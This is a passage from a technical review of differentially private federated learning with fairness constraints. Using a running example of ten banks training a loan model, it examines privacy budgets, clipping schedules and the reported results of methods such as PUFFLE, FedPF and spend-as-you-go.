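$$\varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2 + \varepsilon_3, \qquad \delta = \delta_1 + \delta_2 + \delta_3$$

This sum is valid but higher than necessary. Suppose three equal parts, each with Gaussian noise and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, have $\varepsilon$ values that sum to 5. Adding up their privacy losses instead of their $\varepsilon$ values would give an $\varepsilon$ of about 2.9 for the same noise.

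The measurement that guides the weight is extremely noisy. One record can change a batch's gap by up to 100 points if it is the only member of its group, so Corbucci and colleagues add noise on that scale. With a noise multiplier of 1, the error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 100 points, while the gap in their main experiment was 17. Adding noise to counts instead would avoid this, since one record changes a count by only 1 however small the group is. A client would then also know when a group was too small to measure.

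The published PUFFLE algorithm adds no noise to some of its computations. A client sets its starting weight from its exact gap, so a single record can push that gap over the target and switch the weight from 0 to 1, which changes every later gradient. Clients also send the server accuracy and fairness figures without noise. The privacy argument treats the penalty as ordinary clipped training, so it does not cover how one record can change the other records' gradients through the group sizes or the direction of the gap. The true privacy loss could therefore exceed the stated $\varepsilon$.

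### What PUFFLE costs in accuracy

The main test was to predict whether a person was smiling, using about 200,000 celebrity photographs from the CelebA dataset. Corbucci and colleagues divided the photographs among 150 clients, 100 for training and 50 for testing, and removed photographs of men from half of the clients. Without privacy or a penalty, the gap between men and women was 17 points and accuracy was 90.8%. Privacy alone, at an $\varepsilon$ of 5, reduced accuracy to 87.4%.

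The table compares a fixed fairness weight with the adaptive one at the same $\varepsilon$, averaged over five runs. The loss is the drop in accuracy compared with the model without privacy or a penalty, as Corbucci and colleagues summarise it. The accuracy and gap come from their full results:

| Target gap | Fixed: loss | Adaptive: loss | Fixed: accuracy, gap | Adaptive: accuracy, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
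| 12 points (25% cut) | 6% | 8% | 83.0%, 11.8 points | 81.5%, 10.3 points |
| 9 points (50% cut) | 13% | 9% | 77.4%, 10.2 points | 80.7%, 8.5 points |
| 4 points (75% cut) | 11% | 17% | 77.5%, 4.0 points | 68.3%, 4.0 points |

The two sets of figures don't agree. At the strictest target, accuracy with the adaptive weight fell from 90.8% to 68.3%, a loss of 22.5 points, or 25% of the original accuracy, instead of 17%.

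On either set of figures, the adaptive weight does better at one target and worse at the other two. Corbucci and colleagues claim only that the results are comparable and that a target gap is easier to interpret than a weight. Those claims are reasonable, but the adaptive version still needs tuning. It replaces one number with a step size and a momentum, and they tuned both versions with the target in mind.

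Luck in that search seems to matter as much as the type of weight. At a target of 12 points, raising $\varepsilon$ from 5 to 8 should have raised accuracy, but accuracy fell from 83.0% to 68.6% with the fixed weight and from 81.5% to 79.2% with the adaptive one. Without privacy noise, a target of 6 points gave a gap of 0.3 points and an accuracy of 62.9%, lower than the private models reached with the same target.

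The loss of accuracy also depends heavily on the data. With US census records divided by state among 51 clients and an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the adaptive weight cut the gap from 23.6 to 6.7 points, and accuracy fell only from 78.2% to 77.1%. On Dutch census data at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, a similar cut in the gap, from 24.6 to 4.7 points, reduced accuracy from 81.0% to 63.3%. Both tests used a simple linear model, the kind the banks would probably choose. The banks can't tell from these results which case theirs resembles, but Hamman and Dutta's calculation of the best possible accuracy would give them some idea before training.

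### FedPF's learner and auditor

Sun and colleagues describe the trade-off between loss and fairness as a game. In FedPF, the clients are the learner and try to reduce errors, while the server is the auditor and raises the fairness weights where it finds a gap. Equalised odds has a weight $\lambda_{a,y}$ for each combination of group and outcome.

The learner turns these weights into prices. Refusing a good payer costs 1, and approving one costs

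$$\frac{\lambda_{a,y} - \mu_y}{p_{a,y}}$$

where $\mu_y$ is the average weight for that outcome and $p_{a,y}$ is the share of records with that group and outcome. Suppose the auditor's weight is 0.3 for older good payers and 0.1 for younger ones, who make up 58% and 10% of the banks' loans. Approving an older good payer then costs 0.17, and approving a younger one costs −1, which is a reward. The learner gains 0.83 by approving the older borrower instead of refusing them, and 2 by approving the younger one. Approving a defaulter costs 1 plus a similar adjustment.

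The clients apply randomised response to the sensitive attribute before calculating these penalties and rewards. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, about 68% of the good payers reported as under 30 would actually be older. Most of the reward meant for younger borrowers would therefore go to people who don't need it.

Sun and colleagues don't count the privacy loss from redrawing the noisy attribute in every mini-batch, so the total $\varepsilon$ in their five-round experiments can be five times the stated value. The algorithm also doesn't specify how the auditor gets the clients' group gaps, which it needs to update the weights. The clients send only their models and the weights they already had.

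The theory is weaker than it looks. Sun and colleagues bound how much worse FedPF's error is than that of the best classifier that meets the fairness and privacy requirements. Apart from logarithmic factors and ordinary sampling error, the upper bound is proportional to

$$\frac{B^2\,\tau^4\,T^{3/2}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $B$ caps the fairness weights and $T$ is the number of rounds. Tightening the tolerance from 10 points to 5 would divide this term by 16. The best fair classifier may itself get worse as the tolerance tightens, so the bound doesn't say that strict fairness is free. But it does say that strict fairness is easier to learn from noisy attributes, which is implausible, since telling a gap of 1 point from a gap of 2 takes more data than telling 10 from 20.

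Their lower bound contains $\log(1/\tau)$, so it grows without limit as the tolerance approaches zero, while the upper bound shrinks. For a small enough tolerance, the lower bound exceeds the upper one, so they can't both be right. The lower bound also eventually exceeds 1, the highest possible error rate. Sun and colleagues only sketch their proofs, and they take their main terms from lemmas that Jagielski and colleagues proved for a centralised algorithm with a different kind of noise. Neither bound is reliable enough for the banks to use in choosing a tolerance.

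### The evidence for FedPF

Sun and colleagues tested FedPF on six Raspberry Pi computers, each acting as a client. Their main comparison uses US census records with age as the sensitive attribute, averaged over three runs. The other methods were not designed for group fairness, but Sun and colleagues added fairness measures to their local training. FPFL and PUFFLE were not among them. The table gives the group gap as a fraction, with the spread over runs:

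| $\varepsilon$ | FedPF | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.711 ± 0.191 | 0.656 ± 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 0.715 ± 0.029 | 0.667 ± 0.181 |
| 1 | 0.690 ± 0.229 | 0.745 ± 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.396 ± 0.227 | 0.783 ± 0.216 |
| 100 | 0.368 ± 0.259 | 0.827 ± 0.176 |

They conclude that FedPF has the lowest bias of all the methods even under strict privacy, but in their own results it came second at both of the strictest settings. At an $\varepsilon$ of 1, it came first by much less than the spread. It was clearly ahead only at 10 and 100, where randomised response reports the true attribute more than 99.99% of the time and protects practically nobody. If the spreads are standard deviations, even those leads are just 2.1 and 2.5 standard errors, which is only suggestive with three runs.

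Accuracy was about 84% throughout, so FedPF's lower gaps did not come with more errors. But its smallest gap was still 37 points, so a bank with a tolerance of 5 points would reject every model in the table. Without privacy, a tolerance of 0.01 reduced the gap by 29% to 43% on three datasets compared with no fairness constraint, so the penalty has an effect when the attributes are accurate.

Sun and colleagues also claim that moderate fairness improves accuracy before stricter fairness reduces it. This is reasonable, because a penalty can stop a model from fitting quirks of the majority group. But the experiment they cite varies the privacy budget $\varepsilon$ and keeps the tolerance at 0.1. With the fairness constraint on, the model's loss first fell and then rose as $\varepsilon$ increased. Testing the claim would require varying the tolerance at a fixed $\varepsilon$ and measuring accuracy.

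An earlier paper with the same first author, *Toward the Tradeoffs between Privacy, Fairness and Utility in Federated Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), offers another explanation for such patterns. It found that adding noise to fair models raised their accuracy, and attributed this to the noise loosening the fairness constraint. If so, the models gained accuracy by becoming less fair. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues' first census result is slightly better evidence that fairness can help accuracy, which rose from 84.7% to 85.1% while the gap almost disappeared. But the fair model trained for a quarter as many rounds, and a difference of 0.4 points could easily be due to chance.

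### Tightening the tolerance during training

RaCO-DP, FPFL, PUFFLE and FedPF all change the fairness weight during training and keep the tolerance fixed. The banks could also start with a loose tolerance and tighten it, to prevent a large initial excess from driving the weight too high. This is a risk when the weight reacts quickly or has momentum.

In the example where the gap is $13 - 10\lambda$ points, let $\gamma$ be 0.15 per point instead of 0.05. With a fixed tolerance of 5 points, the first update raises the weight from 0 to 1.2 and the gap falls to 1 point, even without noise. If the tolerance instead tightens from 11 points to 9, 7 and then 5, the gap falls from 13 points to 10, 8.5, 6.3 and then 4.4. The gap still ends slightly below the 5-point target, but the model loses little accuracy unnecessarily.

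A schedule chosen before training doesn't depend on anyone's data, so it uses none of the privacy budget. A schedule that reacts to gaps the banks have already released with noise uses no additional budget. Changing the noise from round to round, as Kiani and colleagues do, does affect the budget. Tightening the tolerance doesn't make the measurements more accurate, and the final tolerance needs enough rounds to take effect. The slower weight from the earlier example took about 14 rounds to halve the excess, so with that weight the banks should reach 5 points well before round 100.

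## Spreading the privacy budget over training rounds

So far, the ten banks have added the same amount of noise in each of their 100 rounds, with a privacy loss of 0.001 per round and 0.1 in total. The loss can also vary between rounds. If it were 0.0005 in each of 50 rounds and 0.0015 in each of the other 50, $\varepsilon$ would still be 2.45. The noise would then have a standard deviation of 32 in the rounds with the smaller loss and 18 in the others, instead of 22 throughout. This makes the model more accurate only if noise reduces accuracy more in some rounds than in others, and the banks add less noise in those rounds.

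### The square-root rule

Biccari and Song (2026), in *When to Spend Privacy*, measure the damage as the expected squared distance between the final model's parameters and those that the same training would have produced without noise. They also study a simplified version of training, in which each later step changes a small error in the parameters by fixed proportions. The damage is then a sum over rounds:

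$$\text{cost} = \sum_t \frac{a_t}{q_t}$$

where $q_t$ is the privacy charge of round $t$ and $a_t$ measures how much noise in that round affects the final model. Doubling a round's charge halves the variance of its noise, and so halves its cost.

A little extra charge in round $t$ reduces the cost at a rate of $a_t/q_t^2$. If this rate were higher in one round than in another, the banks could reduce the total cost by moving charge to the round with the higher rate. The best schedule therefore makes the rate equal in all rounds, which means that each charge is proportional to the square root of $a_t$. With a total charge of $R$,

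$$q_t = R\,\frac{\sqrt{a_t}}{\sum_s \sqrt{a_s}}$$

In an example with three rounds, $a$ equals 1, 4 and 9, and the charges total 1. With equal charges, the sum of each round's $a$ divided by its charge is 3 + 12 + 27 = 42. The rule gives charges of 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2, which lower the sum to 6 + 12 + 18 = 36. Charges directly proportional to $a$ give too much of the budget to the rounds with large $a$, and the sum is 14 + 14 + 14 = 42 again.

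The value of $a_t$ depends on the learning rate, which multiplies the noise along with the gradient; the clipping bound, which sets how much noise a given privacy loss requires; and how much later rounds shrink or amplify the resulting error. Late rounds should get more of the budget if errors shrink, because early noise then partly fades, and early rounds should get more if errors grow.

Suppose each round of the banks' training shrinks any error already in the parameters by 1% (an invented figure). Noise from the first round then reaches the final model at 37% of its original size, so the rule gives the first round 37% of the last round's charge. The table compares the cost of four schedules with the cost of equal charges:

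| Schedule | Noise at the start and end | If errors don't fade | If errors fade by 1% per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal charges | 22, 22 | same | same |
| Three times as much per round in the second half | 32, 18 | 33% higher | 2% higher |
| Three times as much per round in the first half | 18, 32 | 33% higher | 64% higher |
| Square-root rule for fading errors | 29, 18 | 9% higher | 8% lower |

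The right schedule saves 8%, about the same benefit as raising $\varepsilon$ from 2.45 to 2.55, but a badly chosen one can lose far more. Even when late rounds should get more of the privacy budget, tripling their allocation is slightly worse than not adjusting the allocations at all.

The rule accounts for the damage from noise but not from clipping. Biccari and Song derived it for centralised training, but it should carry over to the banks if each takes one gradient step per round and secure aggregation adds up the results. Longer local training would need a different model.

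### Why published schedules disagree

Some authors recommend spending more at the start of training. Wei, Nait-Abdesselam and Jammine (2026), in *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation*, propose reducing each round's $\varepsilon$ by a constant factor:

$$\varepsilon_t = \varepsilon_{\text{total}}\,\frac{\alpha^{t-1}}{\sum_{i=1}^{T} \alpha^{i-1}}, \quad 0 < \alpha < 1$$

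With $\alpha = 0.98$ and 100 rounds, the last round gets 14% as much of the privacy budget as the first. The paper's reason for this is that gradients tend to be larger early on. It doesn't test the schedule, since its experiments use a fixed $\varepsilon$, on a synthetic problem in which the model has to learn to add two numbers and 1.

Large gradients are a good reason for spending more of the privacy budget in early rounds only if the clipping bound is also larger in those rounds, because the noise depends on the bound and not on the gradients. With a fixed bound, large gradients are easier to distinguish from the noise than small ones, which seems to be a reason to spend less in early rounds.

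Kiani and colleagues recommend using more of the privacy budget in later rounds. They argue that a model first learns coarse features, which it can learn despite heavy noise, and later learns fine detail, which requires less noise. The research they cite for this is about neural networks, so the argument may not apply to logistic regression.

The square-root rule can support opposite schedules for different training runs. A falling learning rate is a reason to use more of the privacy budget in early rounds, but if errors from those rounds fade as training continues, there is also a reason to save more of it for later.

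Biccari and Song tested this with an algorithm that simulates noisy training on public data and moves charge to the rounds where noise does the most damage. They then fixed the schedule and used it to train on separate data that played the part of the private records. The table gives the change in squared error compared with equal charges, averaged over ten runs:

| Task | Where the schedule spends more | Squared error |
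|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on generated tabular data | late rounds | 1.0% to 1.8% lower |
| Clothing images, constant learning rate | almost no difference between rounds | within 0.02% |
| Clothing images, learning rate raised partway | after the increase | 27.45% lower |
| Clothing images, training only the final classifier | early rounds, in the two runs shown | 4.3% to 7.7% lower |

In the third task, a much simpler method did as well as the optimised schedule. It set each round's share of the privacy budget in proportion to that round's learning rate, which is the square-root rule with every other factor left out, and it reduced the error by 27.47%. Predictions improved less. With a total budget of 0.25, the optimised schedule raised accuracy from 68.6% to 69.4%, closing about a third of the gap to the model without noise, and learning-rate scaling gave almost the same result.

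The fourth task shows where the rule can fail. The rule calculates how errors would grow or shrink along the path that training would take without noise, but real training leaves that path. In one run, the rule's formula predicted that the simulated schedule would have a 44% larger error than the rule's schedule, but in a full simulation with noise, its error was 32% smaller. Biccari and Song chose this run because it showed the largest gain at its privacy level. On average, the simulated schedule's advantage over the rule was 3% to 5% and not statistically significant.

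The ten banks' problem is most like the first task. If they train a logistic regression with a constant learning rate, they can expect to save less than 2% by splitting the privacy budget unevenly across rounds, so an equal split is good enough. If they change the learning rate during training, they should change each round's share of the budget in proportion.

### Lowering the clipping bound late in training

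The banks can also reduce the noise in later rounds without changing how much of the privacy budget each round uses. *PAC-DP* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) keeps each client's clipping bound constant for the first 60% of rounds and then lowers it along a cosine curve to a tenth of its starting value. For the banks, the bound would stay at 1 for 60 rounds, reach about 0.55 by round 80 and end near 0.1. The noise would fall with it, from 22 to 12 and then to about 2. Each round would still use 0.001 because the maximum effect of one record on the sum falls by the same factor as the noise.

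Lowering the clipping bound helps only if the gradients become shorter too. Clipping shrinks a gradient longer than the original bound by the same factor as the noise, so the ratio of gradient to noise doesn't change. A gradient shorter than the lowered bound keeps its full length while the noise shrinks, so the ratio improves.

If errors from earlier rounds don't fade, the falling clipping bound cuts the banks' error from noise by 23% when every round uses the same share of the privacy budget. The square-root rule would then move some of the budget to the early rounds, where the bound is still high, and cut the remaining error by another 11%. A late-heavy schedule and a falling clipping bound therefore partly work against each other, although both are meant to reduce noise near the end of training.

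Zhou and colleagues report large gains in accuracy. On handwritten digits at an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, their method reached 94.3%, while four other private methods reached between 30.5% and 62.4%. On records of 920 heart patients from four hospitals, it reached 74.4% at the same $\varepsilon$. They choose the bound's starting value by simulating training on public data at several values of $\varepsilon$ and fitting a curve. But none of their experiments separates the effect of this starting value from the effect of lowering the bound during training.

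They suggest that the curve can also supply clipping bounds for values of $\varepsilon$ outside the simulated range, but this can give meaningless results. At the banks' $\varepsilon$ of 2.45, their curve for digits gives a bound of about −2.2, and a clipping bound must be positive.

A falling bound could also bring back the reversed update from the earlier two-parameter example. Suppose that, late in training, older borrowers' gradients have a length of 0.1 and younger borrowers' a length of 0.8, each a tenth of what it was in that example. A bound of 1 clips none of them, and the update helps both groups, but a bound of 0.1 shortens only the younger borrowers' gradients, and the update again makes their predictions worse. The banks could detect this from noisy counts of clipped gradients in each age band.

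### Spend-as-you-go

Kiani and colleagues built a complete federated method, called spend-as-you-go, around late spending. Each client has its own $\varepsilon$, and the guarantee covers the client's whole dataset. Training has a saving phase and a spending phase, and all the settings are fixed before it begins:

1. In every round, the client divides its remaining budget equally among the remaining rounds. It chooses the noise that would use exactly one share if it took part with the normal probability of 0.9.
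2. In a saving round, it takes part with a lower probability, such as 0.6. The privacy charge is roughly proportional to the square of this probability, so the client spends only $(0.6/0.9)^2$, or 44%, of the share.
3. It spreads the unspent part over the rounds still to come.
4. From the switch onwards, here round 13 of 25, it takes part with a probability of 0.9 and spends its full share.

This client spends 0.44 times as much of its budget in the first round as it would under an even split, 0.62 times as much in the twelfth and 1.44 times as much in each of the last 13. Its noise relative to the clipping bound falls by only about 17% between the first round and the spending phase, so most of the saving comes from taking part less often.

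Clients with a smaller $\varepsilon$ get a lower clipping bound, so every client can add the same amount of noise and stay within its own privacy budget.

The table compares accuracy with that of a method that also gives clients their own budgets but spends them evenly:

| Dataset | Clients' $\varepsilon$ | No privacy | Even spending | Spend-as-you-go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing images | 10, 20 or 30 | 73.0% | 65.5% | 70.6% |
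| Handwritten digits | 10, 15 or 20 | 90.2% | 76.9% | 83.8% |
| US census income | 10, 20 or 30 | 78.9% | 70.9% | 77.5% |
| Colour photographs | 25, 50 or 100 | 44.4% | 35.0% | 35.4% |

Kiani and colleagues give the first three gains as 7.8%, 8.9% and 9.3%, which are relative increases. In percentage points, these gains are 5.1, 6.9 and 6.6, and the gain on the photographs is only 0.4. When every client had an $\varepsilon$ of 10, spend-as-you-go was more accurate than spending the budget evenly, by 3 points on both clothing and digits and by 12 points on the census data.

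The census result is the most relevant to the banks but the least convincing. About 76% of the people in this dataset earn $50,000 or less, so a model that predicted this for everyone would be more accurate than the one trained with even spending and within 2 percentage points of the one trained with spend-as-you-go. Another table reports exactly the same two accuracies for handwritten digits with 75 clients, so one of the tables is probably wrong.

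On digits, loosening the clients' $\varepsilon$ from 10, 15 and 20 to 10, 20 and 30 lowered accuracy by 12 points with even spending and 11 points with spend-as-you-go, when it should have raised it. At the looser budgets, doubling the number of rounds to 50 raised the accuracy of even spending from 64.5% to 89.6%, 1.2 points behind spend-as-you-go. The number of rounds mattered more than the schedule there, but on clothing images spend-as-you-go led by about 4 points at both 50 and 100 rounds.

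The timing of the switch mattered more for digits than for clothing images. On digits, moving it from round 13 to round 7 or 19, or giving clients different switching rounds, lowered accuracy by roughly 3 to 5 points. On clothing images, the same changes moved accuracy by at most 1.3 points in either direction. Every variant was more accurate than spending the budget evenly. The experiments didn't include a schedule that spent more at the start, so they don't show whether saving the budget for late rounds works better than spending it early.

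### When choosing a schedule costs privacy

Choosing any of the schedules above uses none of the privacy budget, because the schedules depend only on the round number, the chosen $\varepsilon$ or public data. The same is true of a tolerance that tightens on a fixed plan.

This changes if the schedule depends on private data. Suppose the banks halve the noise whenever the average loss on their loans exceeds 0.5, and Ana's loan moves that average from just below 0.5 to just above it. The noise then has a standard deviation of 11 if her loan is in the data and 22 if it isn't. An attacker who knew all the other loans could subtract their gradients from the released sum and measure the spread of what is left. With 100 parameters, this gives the standard deviation to within about 7%, which is easily enough to tell 11 from 22 and so learn whether Ana's loan is in the data.

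Biccari and Song prove that choosing a schedule privately is safe if the privacy budget it uses is added to the budget used for training. The schedule therefore has to reduce the error from noise enough to make up for the budget used to choose it. If the banks used 0.01 of their total budget of 0.1 to choose a schedule, they would have 0.09 left for training, and the schedule would have to reduce that error by more than 10% to be worthwhile. In the example where errors fade by 1% per round, the best schedule reduces the error from noise by only 8%.

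Other adjustments use little enough of the privacy budget to be worth making. Global scaling, for instance, relies on a noisy count of long gradients. Kiani and colleagues compare their method with a 2021 method by Andrew and colleagues, which adjusts the clipping bound using a noisy count of the clients whose updates are within it. The 2021 method adds slightly more noise to the updates to offset the privacy loss from these counts.

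The banks could do the same with loan records. If they spent 5% of each round's privacy budget on the count, its noise would have a standard deviation of 100, which is an error of 0.1 percentage points among 100,000 loans. The noise in the gradients would rise by only 2.6%.

Not every recent method accounts for such choices. In their experiments, Wei and colleagues set the clipping bound to the median norm of the unclipped gradients over training. That median depends on the training records, but they neither add noise to it nor count it against the budget. Their data were synthetic, so no one's privacy was at risk, but with real loan records the total privacy loss could exceed the reported $\varepsilon$.

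Zhou and colleagues' clipping bound passes this test if the data behind their simulations are public. But they also want those data to reflect the clients' overall distribution. If the banks used their own statistics to make the simulated loans more realistic, they would have to add noise to those statistics before releasing them and count the release against the privacy budget.

The same applies to client-specific budgets. If a bank chose a smaller $\varepsilon$ because of something in its records, the choice could reveal that information. The bank should base the choice on policy instead.

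### Schedules and the group gap

The papers on these schedules report overall accuracy and error, not gaps between groups. Kiani and colleagues could have compared men and women in the census data but give only overall accuracy. Biccari and Song's image data have no demographic groups.

A schedule that is best overall can be bad for one group. In the three-round example, suppose the noise in successive rounds has weights of 1, 4 and 9 for older borrowers' predictions, and 9, 4 and 1 for younger borrowers'. Splitting the budget equally across rounds gives both groups a total weighted noise of 42. The schedule that reduces this total to 36 for older borrowers raises it to 68 for younger ones. No schedule can get both totals below 41.8.

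These weights are deliberately extreme, but the banks could estimate the real ones on public or synthetic loans. Biccari and Song's formula can weight errors in some parameters more heavily than errors in others. The banks could use it to calculate a separate weighted error for each age band and reject any schedule that makes either band worse off than splitting the privacy budget equally across rounds would.

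Client-specific budgets are a more direct threat to fairness. Under the approximation that Kiani and colleagues use, a client's charge is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\text{probability of taking part} \times \text{clipping bound}}{\text{noise}}\right)^2$$

The numerator is the largest contribution the client can be expected to make to a round, so if the noise stays the same, the client can use less of its privacy budget only by reducing its maximum influence on the model. Giving its updates extra weight to make up for rounds it missed would cancel this reduction.

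In the clothing experiment, the clipping bound for clients with an $\varepsilon$ of 10 is about 41% of the bound for clients with an $\varepsilon$ of 30, and they take part in 50% of saving rounds, compared with 70% for the other clients. Their largest expected contribution is about 29% of the other clients' at the start of training and about 45% in the spending phase. If a demographic group is concentrated among the clients with the lower $\varepsilon$, the model learns less from that group.

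Kiani and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that clients' budgets are unrelated to their data, and they assign budgets at random in their experiments. Without that assumption, their error bound has an extra term, which disappears if all clients take part equally often or would send the same update on average.

For example, suppose half the clients would raise a parameter by 1 and take part 70% of the time, while the other half would lower it by 1 and take part 50% of the time. If all clients took part equally often, the updates would cancel out on average. Instead, the parameter rises by an average of 0.17 per round, which pushes the model towards the less cautious clients' data throughout the saving phase.

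Suppose the phone-app bank insists on an $\varepsilon$ of 1 while the other nine accept 2.45. With equal noise, its clipping bound would have to be 0.42 instead of 1. The bank holds about 6% of all loans to younger borrowers and 1% of those to older ones, so the largest total contribution would fall by 3.5% for the younger group and 0.7% for the older one. If cautious banks held half of the loans to younger borrowers and a tenth of those to older ones, the reductions would be 29% and 6%.

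The banks could instead keep every clipping bound at 1 and let the phone-app bank add more noise. If each bank adds enough noise to protect its own records, the phone-app bank's noise would rise from 22 to 53, and the noise in the total from 71 to 86. Every bank's customers would then share the loss of accuracy from the extra noise, and the phone-app bank's younger borrowers would keep their influence on the model.

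## Setting the privacy and fairness parameters together

The ten banks have to choose their privacy and fairness settings together. Measuring the gap more precisely leaves less of the privacy budget for training, and a noisy measurement limits how fast the fairness weight can safely change. Before training starts, the banks should therefore list every planned use of the data in one ledger.

### One ledger for each person

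Suppose the banks allow a total privacy charge of 0.5 per record, five times as much as before. With $\delta = 10^{-5}$,

$$\varepsilon = 0.5 + 2\sqrt{0.5 \times 11.5} \approx 5.3$$

With the $\delta$ of $10^{-6}$ from the earlier examples, $\varepsilon$ would be 5.8. The banks could divide the charge like this:

| Release | Times | Charge each time | Total for a past borrower | Total for a test applicant |
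|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Clipped gradients | 100 | 0.0043 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Approvals by age band | 10 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Tuning on public data | any | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Final evaluation | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The test applicants have their own column because the banks don't train on their records. Papernot and Steinke (2021) point out in *Hyperparameter Tuning with Renyi Differential Privacy* that evaluating a model on held-out records doesn't use up the training records' budget. A test applicant who also has a past loan would have a total charge of 0.6.

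The group statistics use only 0.07 of the privacy budget of 0.5, which raises the noise in each round's gradients from 10.0 to 10.8 times the clipping bound.

Filtering the loans for fairness before training would use much more of the privacy budget, because removing one record can change which other records pass the filter. *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier* (Yaghini, Liu and colleagues, 2023) analyses a filter that processes records from two groups in a fixed order. At a tolerance of 5 points, its theorem counts one changed record as three. The privacy loss grows with the square of that number, so the banks' 0.5 would become 4.5 and $\varepsilon$ would be about 19.

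### How often to measure the gap

The smallest group determines how precise the measurements must be. Take a bank with 5,000 loans, 500 of them to borrowers under 30, that wants to limit its local gap. If $m$ measurements share a total charge of $R$, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{m}{2R}}$$

With $R = 0.05$ and a measurement in each of the 100 rounds, the noise is about 32 people, or 6 percentage points for a group of 500. Measuring every tenth round reduces it to 10 people, or 2 points. Each borrower belongs to one bank and one age band, so releasing the counts from all ten banks causes no more privacy loss than releasing one bank's counts. Adding up the counts gives a global gap with noise of about 0.2 points.

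Reducing the local noise much further would not help, because even without privacy noise, the approval rate among 500 borrowers typically differs by about 2 points from the rate among future applicants.

The banks can keep applying the fairness penalty between measurements. When every round uses all the loans, the gradient of the demographic parity gap depends on the group sizes and the direction of the gap, and the banks already have noisy values for both.

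### How fast the fairness weight can move

In the earlier example, each extra 0.1 of fairness weight narrowed the gap by one point. A step size of 0.04 per point then corrects 40% of the excess at each update. More generally, if each update corrects a fraction $a$ of the excess and the measurement noise is $\sigma$ points, the true gap eventually fluctuates around its target with a standard deviation of

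$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{a}{2 - a}}$$

To keep this below $w$ points, the banks need

$$a \le \frac{2w^2}{\sigma^2 + w^2}$$

With noise of 2 points and a limit of 1 point, $a$ can be at most 0.4, and the excess takes about 14 rounds to halve. If the banks measured every round, with noise of 6 points, $a$ could be at most about 0.05. Halving the excess would still take about 14 rounds, because many small, noisy corrections average out to the same result as a few larger, more precise ones.

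How often the gap is measured matters more if the method reacts strongly to a single measurement. FPFL, for example, switches its penalty off whenever the measured gap is within the tolerance. If the tolerance is 5 points, a true gap of 9 points would appear to fall within it about a quarter of the time with noise of 6 points, and about 2% of the time with noise of 2 points. Waiting ten rounds also gives the model time to respond to the last change in the weight.

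The banks can use public data to estimate how strongly the gap responds to the weight, then correct the estimate using the first few measurements. The correction causes no further privacy loss because the banks have already released those measurements.

### Safety margin and stopping

The banks should aim for a gap smaller than their tolerance of 5 points. For the bank with 500 younger borrowers, the fluctuation contributes an error of 1 point, noise in the group size about 0.6 points and sampling error about 2.3 points. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points. To be 95% confident of staying within the tolerance, the bank needs a margin of 1.645 times that, or 4.2 points, so it has to aim for a gap of 0.8 points. For the global gap, the margin is about 0.7 points and the target is 4.3 points.

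Applying the same tolerance to local and global gaps would therefore be much stricter for small banks. With a local tolerance of 8 points, this bank could aim for a gap of 3.8 points.

The weight also needs time to take effect. With a target of 0.8 points, the excess starts at about 12 points and shrinks to about 0.6 after six updates, so the banks shouldn't judge the result before round 60. At round 100, they can average the last three measurements to decide whether the model is ready for final evaluation.

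The banks shouldn't choose a round just because it has the smallest measured fairness gap. If the true gap stayed the same throughout, the lowest of ten measurements, each with noise of standard deviation 2 points, would be about 3 points too low on average. If the banks stop early, they should still report the full planned privacy loss, unless their privacy analysis covers a budget that depends on the outcome.

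### Signs of a bad setting

| What the banks observe | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The gap alternates regularly between too large and too small | Each update corrects more than the whole excess | A smaller step for the weight |
| The weight jumps irregularly and the measured gap often changes sign | Measurement noise | Fewer measurements or a smaller step |
| The weight keeps rising but the gap doesn't narrow | Clipping weakens the penalty, or no useful model can meet the target | A higher clipping bound or a looser tolerance |
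| The gap is near zero and the model approves almost everyone or no one | The model predicts one class | A smaller weight or less gradient noise |

Clipping alone can keep a model far from its target. When Yaghini and colleagues set RaCO-DP's limit on false negatives to zero, models with a clipping bound of 2 or less still missed over 60% of positive cases, so more privacy budget would not have helped. A model that predicts only one class is easier to spot than this clipping problem, because it already shows up in the noisy counts of approvals.

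### Mapping accuracy, gap and epsilon

The banks also need to know which combinations of accuracy, gap and $\varepsilon$ are possible. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues would give decision-makers a Pareto frontier, the set of models that can't do better on one goal without doing worse on another. They argue that engineers should not choose between these goals by fixing technical settings.

When Corbucci and colleagues tested PUFFLE at its strictest target on celebrity photographs, the adaptive weight gave the same gap as the fixed weight but lower accuracy, so the adaptive model is not on the frontier. A frontier can't get worse as $\varepsilon$ rises, because a model trained at an $\varepsilon$ of 5 also meets a limit of 8. So where PUFFLE lost accuracy at the looser limit, the search had probably missed better settings.

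Yaghini, Liu and colleagues trained models with two methods to draw their frontiers. FairDP-SGD adds a fairness penalty to ordinary private training but measures the gap on public data. FairPATE trains many "teacher" models on separate parts of the private data. The teachers vote on labels for public records, with noise added to the votes, and a new model learns from the labeled records. FairPATE withholds any label that would push the gap over the tolerance. This check uses only the noisy votes, so it causes no additional privacy loss.

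These are three of FairPATE's results on face photographs, where the task was to predict gender and race was the sensitive attribute:

| Priority | $\varepsilon$ | Gap | Accuracy | Cases answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 8.65 | 1 point | 83.8% | 78% |
| Privacy | 2 | 13 points | 74.0% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 10 | 20 points | 82.9% | 97% |

Both methods can withhold a prediction that would widen the gap between groups too far. The fairest model withheld predictions in 22% of cases, which is probably why it looks the most accurate. Without this option, FairDP-SGD became useless at very small gaps. A bank would still have to decide on the applicants its model did not assess, and the gap could reappear in those decisions.

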